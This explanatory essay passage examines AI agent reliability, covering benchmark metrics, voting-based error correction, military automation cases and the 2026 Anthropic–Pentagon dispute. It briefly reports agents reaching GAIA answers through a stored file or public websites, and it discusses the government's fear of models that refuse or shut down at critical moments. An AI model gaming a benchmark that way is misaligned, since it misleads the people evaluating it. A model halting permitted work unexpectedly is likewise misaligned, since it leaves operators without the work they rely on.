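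The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict between Mittal and Hamilton. Mittal reports that the hazard rises during a task, because accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. But the hazard rate covers only agents that have not failed yet, while Mittal's average includes steps after the first error, when an agent with a wrong balance in its ledger will keep getting wrong answers. Accuracy can therefore fall over a run even if an agent that has not failed is no more likely to fail at step thirty than at step three.

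If success falls faster than compounding implies, the chance of a first fatal error at each step must be higher on longer tasks. The agent might be running short of working memory, or the longer tasks might be harder from the start. Khanal and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but harder tasks seem a more natural explanation, since an agent that fails so early has had little time to accumulate errors or fill its working memory.

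Independent compounding is best treated as a null model, which describes what to expect if every step were equally risky and earlier steps didn't affect later ones. It gives a sensible first estimate and shows that 99% reliability per step is poor over 100 steps. But it doesn't mean that every agent will fail if the task is long enough. An agent that finds and fixes its errors can keep its rate of unrepaired errors very low, and people complete projects of thousands of steps despite making mistakes throughout.

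### Decline in real work

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main figures: the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

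*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such field data with an extrapolation from benchmark scores, which put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the corresponding horizon in actual work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7-hour figure was reconstructed from other benchmarks, not measured by METR, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the figure would have to be more than a hundred times too high for there to be no gap.

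The OpenAI figures also allow a rough check on the decay models. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours, a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 52 minutes, and a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 implies about 23 minutes. Both are longer than the reported 12 minutes, so the agents fail more often on short tasks than either model predicts.

Accumulated errors can't explain failures on tasks with few steps. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, and a request may also be ambiguous or depend on something only a colleague knows. Such problems can make an agent fail at a task of any length. If a fifth of requests were like this, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however low its error rate per step. Handing over shorter tasks would then improve reliability much less than the compounding formula implies.

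## Do agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

Newer agents complete longer tasks than older ones, and more of the short tasks too. An average success rate can't show whether they have also become more reliable, so Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

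### The twelve metrics

An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The main metric, outcome consistency, scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Three other metrics compare runs by the agent's mix of actions, the order of those actions, and the time and money it used.

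Robustness is the agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers measured it under three kinds of disturbance. They made tools time out or return errors, renamed data fields and changed date formats, and rewrote the instructions with the abbreviations and typos of someone typing in a hurry.

For predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An agent that gives every task 70% and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the operator decide which results to check. The third metric, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus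 the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Better calibration and better discrimination both raise it.

Safety here covers only compliance and harm severity, both of which a language model judged. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. Harm severity is scored only on tasks with a violation, and a higher score means milder harm. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average would hide rare disasters.

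### Two years of results

The preprint covered 14 models released between April 2024 and December 2025. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models released up to mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. Each agent attempted every task five times.

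Both versions conclude that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA these two were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability improved a little on τ-bench, where tasks are more structured.

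The table shows the tracker's average scores for the five least accurate and the five most accurate of the 15 agents. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
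| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Brier metric | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Harm severity | 0.54 | 0.61 |

More capable agents tend to be more reliable. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, although each additional ten percentage points of accuracy corresponds to an increase of only about 0.026 in reliability. The more accurate agents' confidence matches their overall success rate much more closely, but is only slightly better at distinguishing the tasks they failed from the ones they completed. The most accurate agent, at 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, so an operator who sent its least confident results to a human reviewer would do little better than by choosing results at random. Rule violations fell from about 15% of tasks to 3%, but the remaining violations were only slightly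 less severe.

### How far to trust the scores

Reliability appears to improve less than accuracy partly because of how the scores work. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so weak agents can score high on consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes only 17% of its tasks, yet only four others have higher outcome consistency. Reliability therefore starts higher than accuracy and has less room to rise. The difference is smaller when improvement is measured by how much closer each score gets to perfect. Between the two groups in the table, the failure rate falls by about two thirds, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by a little under half.

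However, consistency from one run to the next has improved even less than the overall reliability score suggests. About 70% of the difference in that score between the two groups comes from the Brier metric, which can rise without an agent getting any better at judging when it is right. An agent that always claimed to be certain would have a Brier metric exactly equal to its accuracy, so the metric would rise whenever its accuracy did.

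Outside readers found that the preprint's formula for outcome consistency wrongly gave a score of zero to any task on which an agent's five attempts didn't all end the same way, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The corrected formula slightly overstates consistency, because with five attempts an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The researchers also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a stored file or on public websites, and they blocked this access for the final version.

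The high scores for coping with faulty tools may be a poor guide to how agents handle real breakdowns. In the preprint's tests, 20% of tool calls hit a fault, but retries cleared most of these, and only about 2% of calls failed permanently. The τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks, so one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the results.

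Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, describes the researchers' own findings as preliminary. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, says that agents that act on outside systems also need tests of recoverability and governability, roughly whether people can undo an agent's actions and keep control of it. It also warns that rankings can change with the choice of tasks and judge.

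### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds on all k. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

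A second agent with the same average might always succeed on 90% of tasks and never on the rest.

| Agent with 90% average success | At least one success in 8 tries | Success on all 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 99.999999% | 43% |
| Certain success on 90% of tasks, certain failure on 10% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent suits an operator who can try repeatedly and needs only one success, like the attacker in the break-even example. The second suits an operator who needs the same job done correctly every day and can find out which jobs not to give it. A large gap between pass@k and pass^k shows that an agent can do the work but doesn't do it every time. Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap for every model they tested.

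Even the best current models don't consistently answer easy questions that they are able to get right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% if any success in four tries counted. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all four close variants of each question. The best of them, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

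These figures don't measure how often models fail simple questions in general, because the researchers started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. The test is more useful for comparing models. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst, so better models are far more consistent on questions this easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text.

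### Building reliability from unreliable parts

Operators can get a more reliable agent without waiting for a better model. Computer memory and communication lines lose or flip bits all the time, but error correction makes them dependable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models.

The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of 0.1% per move, a model would make about a thousand mistakes. In earlier experiments, leading models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go nearly always failed with more than five or six disks.

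The researchers' system, MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves and sends the model a new request for each one. The request contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the system includes both in the next request. The model never receives the rest of the history, so a long record can't confuse it.

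For each move, MAKER repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong replies agree with each other. The correct answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance of s correct moves in a row is that number raised to the power s. The table shows what voting does for a model that gets 1% of moves wrong.

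| Lead required (k) | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

A lead of four takes about four replies per move on average instead of one, and it reduces the error rate by a factor of nearly a million.

MAKER also discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again. Many systems try to repair a badly formatted answer, but the researchers treat it as a sign that the model has become confused. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it helped because confused replies tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were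 independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long replies and repaired their format.

MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and required a lead of three votes to settle each move. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The first few votes settled nearly every move, though one took 18 rounds.

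The cost grows only a little faster than the length of the task. For a task of s moves, it is proportional to s × ln s, because the required lead rises with ln s. With a 1% error rate and a target of 95% success, a task a million times longer than this one would need a lead of seven votes instead of four. But the splitting is essential. If each request covered 1,000 moves instead of one, the paper's formula implies that the cost would rise about 17,000-fold, because two long sequences of moves would hardly ever match.

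### Where voting fails

MAKER works when someone can specify the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy for the puzzle, and they distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one. A programmer looking for the cause of an unfamiliar fault can't list the steps in advance, because each finding determines what to look at next. The researchers have tried a version in which agents break up the problem themselves, and early results on multiplying long numbers are promising.

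Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. Puzzle moves are easy to compare, but two good drafts of a contract will differ in almost every sentence. Another model could judge whether the drafts amount to the same thing, but it would add its own errors. If a program can check the answer directly, voting isn't needed. An agent that succeeds on half its tries and retries until its code passes the tests will succeed within eight independent tries 99.6% of the time. In that case pass@k does measure what the operator gets. This requires sound tests and steps that can be repeated without consequences, which rules out retrying a bank transfer.

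The hardest requirement to meet is that the replies don't share errors. Voting selects the most common answer, so if a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes make the result worse. Suppose that on one move the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A single reply is correct 40% of the time, but with a required lead of three votes the correct answer wins only 23% of the time. One such move in a million would make the whole run more likely to fail than succeed.

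Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models each had three tries at 2,876 items. All 24 answers were wrong on 16% of the items, so no voting method could have produced the right answer for them. Agents can also fail repeatedly on longer work. GPT-5, for example, failed all six attempts at a third of two-hour tasks. Much office work lacks more than one of these conditions. An agent handling an unusual insurance claim may have no fixed procedure to follow and no program to check its decision, and it may misread the policy the same way every time it tries.

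### Does reliability lag behind, or arrive later?

If reliability simply follows capability after a delay, agents will eventually do reliably what they now do half the time, and time horizons can be used to estimate the delay. In METR's February figures, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is nearly 14 times its 80% horizon. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach the current 50% horizon in about 14 months. For 99% success, the two curves fitted to the four-hour agent imply a delay of two to three years. These estimates assume that horizons grow at the same pace for every success rate.

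Agents' reliability may be falling further behind their capability. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon for the best models grew about fifteenfold, while the 80% horizon grew only about fourfold. However, METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, and the newer 50% figure is very uncertain. At the low end of the range METR gave in March, the 50% horizon would have grown only about fivefold, and most of the difference would disappear.

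The evidence suggests that unreliability is more likely to delay delegation to agents than to limit it permanently. More accurate agents are more reliable on nearly every measure in the tracker, and the best models have the smallest gap on easy questions. The main exception is discrimination, which has stagnated or worsened on GAIA in some of the newest models tested.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly reliable, but they expect agents to remain far from perfect accuracy because people keep setting harder tests. Operators will probably also give agents harder work as they improve. An operator who keeps using agents for the same job can expect newer models to do it more reliably, but one who gives each new model the hardest work it can manage will still see frequent failures.

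## When have armed forces let machines decide?

Since about 1980, armed forces have had some weapons that can find a target and fire on it without an order for each shot. In combat a slow decision can do as much harm as a wrong one, which lowers the reliability a machine needs. The break-even rule assumed that doing without an agent has a value of zero. If waiting for a person carries an expected loss of D, the success rate a machine needs falls from L/(B + L) to (L − D)/(B + L). Once D is as large as L, even a poor machine is better than waiting.

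### Guns that fire by themselves

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and many allied fleets carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches the sky, picks out objects whose speed and course threaten the ship, fires, and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. An anti-ship missile flying near the speed of sound covers its last mile in about five seconds. A sailor who had to judge the track and press a button would use most of that time.

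Leaving a ship's Phalanx gun on standby can be a worse mistake than letting it fire automatically. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew had left the Phalanx on standby, and the attack killed 37 sailors. But the gun can also hit the wrong target. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived.

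Navies accept that risk partly because they control where the gun works. Few harmless objects fly low and straight at a warship at nearly the speed of sound. The gun's short range limits how many bystanders it can hit, and the captain can keep it switched off when friendly aircraft are near. A person lets the machine decide when to fire, having already judged that almost anything it could fire at would be a threat.

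### Two kinds of mistake in air defence

Longer-range weapons give people more time to decide but also put more aircraft within range. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons-control system, had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and it launched the missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

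*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice when it is right. In its account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. That somewhat overstates what Aegis did. It supplied an altitude and a code, and the crew had to identify the aircraft from displays that didn't make it obvious whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The case is better evidence that people under pressure misread correct data than that they distrusted the system.

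In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of Patriot batteries, the US Army's main air-defence missiles, made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and no direct link to their battalion headquarters. They fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, another battery responded to a ballistic missile that did not exist and shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

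*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the initial error, which went uncorrected because established practice favoured the automated settings. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews therefore relied on it too much partly because they were following their training. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require people to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is more at fault than the individual.

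Patriot batteries also tracked far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that dozens of batteries and some 41,000 coalition sorties had created millions of opportunities for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. If batteries misclassified one in a million, several such errors would be likely over the campaign. A battery could make no errors in a test of a few hundred tracks and still be too dangerous to trust around that many friendly aircraft.

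### A fighter that takes the controls

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control. By then the pilot has often blacked out in a tight turn or lost track of which way is up, so another warning would not help.

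The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until a second or two before recovery becomes impossible, later than an alert pilot would. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon have disconnected a system that took control on every low pass. They accepted this one largely because it rarely intervened unnecessarily, and it has since saved more than ten pilots.

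By the time the system acts, the alternative is almost certainly a crash, so a recovery that worked only half the time would still be well worth having, provided it never started in normal flight. The system did, however, have to recognise with near-perfect reliability that the pilot had already failed to act.

### Drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine, jamming has made it hard to keep a person in control of small attack drones. Pilots steer them by live video over a radio link, which tends to break as a drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target while the link still works, and software then steers the drone to it over the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to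 70–80%.

These figures are rough, but the middle of each range implies about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it. A typical drone costs a few hundred dollars, and one that has lost its link would usually miss anyway, so the operator loses little if the software fails and the drone misses harmlessly. A failure in which the drone switched to a civilian car would be much worse, which is a reason to leave the choice of target with the pilot.

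Armed forces have handed over control more slowly than the figures might suggest. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 review of Russian and Ukrainian efforts by Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, found that neither side was using AI-guided drones at scale. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) still described the weapons in use in Ukraine as partially autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Where the cable is practical, the pilot stays in control to the end. That suggests the armies hand over the last stretch of the flight because the radio link fails there, rather than because they think the software has better judgment.

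| Case | Time for a person to decide | If the action is wrong | If nobody acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | About 5 seconds | A friendly aircraft may be lost | The missile may hit the ship | The machine, once switched on |
| Aegis, 1988 | About 7 minutes | 290 people died | A real fighter could have attacked | The crew, against the data |
| Patriot, 2003 (Tornado) | About 1 minute | 2 airmen died | A real missile could have hit the battery | The crew, following the machine |
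| F-16 collision system | A second or two | It spoils a manoeuvre | The pilot probably dies | The machine, unless overridden |
| Drone guidance in Ukraine | Seconds after the link fails | It misses or hits the wrong thing | The drone usually misses | A person picks the target, the machine steers |

Armed forces let machines act alone when a person would have only seconds to decide and inaction is likely to be disastrous. In the two cases where people had a minute or more, they kept the decision and got it wrong, once by ignoring good data and once by accepting a bad classification. Keeping a person in charge did not make up for a confusing display or for training that discouraged doubt.

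### When a false alarm could start a nuclear war

A short deadline isn't enough to justify handing a decision to a machine if a mistake would be intolerable. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors it was a malfunction, and he was right. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that an officer in Petrov's post today might have learned to trust the machine too much, or that a state might have removed the post altogether. Developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system, so they would have to use simulated ones. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how the system would handle a real alert.

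France, China, Britain and the United States have all said that they will not put AI in charge of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that how far a state automates will depend on whether it expects its own weapons to survive a first strike. A state confident that it could retaliate has time to wait and check an alarm, while one that fears losing its arsenal within minutes has a reason to automate, even with the same warning system and error rate. Most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system fit this reasoning. They say it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond, though researchers disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

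### Experiments on trust in military AI

In most military uses, AI advises and a person decides. How safe this is depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

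After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The experiment varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. It also randomly varied whether the advice was right. Participants in the control condition received no advice and could not change their answer.

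The participants' background in AI affected how readily they switched after AI advice. In the researchers' model, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to know its limits. The 16% figure is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

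People also switched slightly more often when the adviser had been through more testing, by 1.7 percentage points for AI advice. Self-confidence had a larger effect. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after more than a quarter of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. The skilled participants also paid more attention to testing, switching after about 20% of recommendations from a well-tested AI and 16% from one still in testing.

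Switching is only a loose measure of automation bias, because it also includes people who change a wrong answer to a right one. Kahn and colleagues measured the bias more directly in a later experiment. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

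| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

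The cadets switched less often than the civilians. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Another table in the paper gives different overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, without explaining the discrepancy, but the cadets switched about 40% less on either set of figures. More of the cadets than of the civilians called AI exciting and useful, but the cadets were also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to believe that it was more accurate than people.

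The accuracy results cover only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians. The researchers estimate that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of the rounds in which it was wrong and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The percentages in the table are instead shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right.

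The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less convincing. According to the paper, they cover rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with any AI advice. The paper counts 516. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then have been counted as rejecting good advice. The civilian numbers have the same problem. The paper's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice may simply result from this way of counting.

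The difference between cadets and civilians could also reflect skill at the task. Civilians scored 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so many of them could hardly do the task. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice that is right half the time. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the cadets' advantage remained, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

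The surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT appeared between them. The researchers argue that this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed, which is reasonable for the task, but people's attitudes to AI may have changed. The cadets were volunteers from one course, 45% of those invited, and had never made such a decision in combat. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm.

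The cadets' response to testing is encouraging but does not show that they could judge reliability for themselves. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one, so the cadets were trusting an uninformative label. In real service, their caution would help only if the tests behind such a label were honest and relevant. People may also catch a smaller share of a machine's remaining errors as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

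### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States used AI advice on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, US Central Command used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. The military says that "humans make final calls", according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

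On Sheridan's scale this is advice, around level 4, and nobody has formally handed the decision to a machine. How much of the decision people still make depends on the time and information they have for each target. Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each person was therefore responsible for about a hundred times as much of the output. They may still have examined every target properly, because software can do the searching and sorting while people still make the judgments. But a reviewer who accepts nearly everything the software recommends adds little protection, regardless of the official procedure.

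A commander can also delegate by setting a confidence threshold. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected combatants in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to consider each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Suppose a commander accepts targets that the system rates as 90% likely to be correct, and those ratings are well calibrated. About 100 of every 1,000 accepted targets would then be mistakes, unless later checks caught them.

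Time pressure here differs from that on a ship under missile attack. A mobile missile launcher may move within minutes, so a slow decision can let it escape, but a building stays where it is. When AI speeds up attacks on fixed targets, commanders still choose whether to use the time saved to check targets more closely or to strike more of them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The design of such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot. That judgment can consist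 of deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, as with the Phalanx. Kahn stresses that people remain responsible for the result even when the weapon acts by itself.

The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request the operator's input before continuing. The design must reduce the chance of failure and the damage a failure would do, and the controls must be clear to trained operators. Developers must test the system again after changes to it.

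Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and before deployment. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, when delay is most dangerous. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

None of this sets a minimum success rate. A single number would make little sense for both a missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts vehicles in a town, but without one, officials must decide how much testing is enough. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. That is feasible for a gun that reacts to speed and direction, but much harder for a general-purpose AI model, which can meet an almost endless variety of situations and whose developer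 may replace it within months.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, disagreed over what counts as reliable enough. Anthropic had provided its model Claude to the US military for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In January the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

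The objection to weapons was largely about reliability, unlike the objection to surveillance, which was mainly about civil liberties. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that they could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops and would need safeguards that do not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

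Government officials objected to a supplier setting the limit. In a post quoted by Fox News, Todd Blanche, the head of the Justice Department, said that the military needs full access to a model it builds into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also argued that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger operations. If a model refused to continue at a critical moment, a commander would consider that a reliability failure too.

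Anthropic feared a weapon that would act when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared a model that would stop when it was needed. Restrictions can reduce the first risk but increase the second. However, a model that might stop without warning is also a poor choice for a role in which nobody can take over. Hegseth's argument is therefore a reason not to depend on Claude, but it doesn't show that Claude would be a reliable weapon without its restrictions.

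Besides choosing another supplier, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March. This label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had made it under two laws.

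On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling still left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and use another company's model. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

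The appeals court held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defense secretary's job, and did not decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Two of the judges had suggested at the hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic could thus cite unreliability as a reason not to hand over lethal decisions, while the government could cite it as a reason not to depend on Anthropic.

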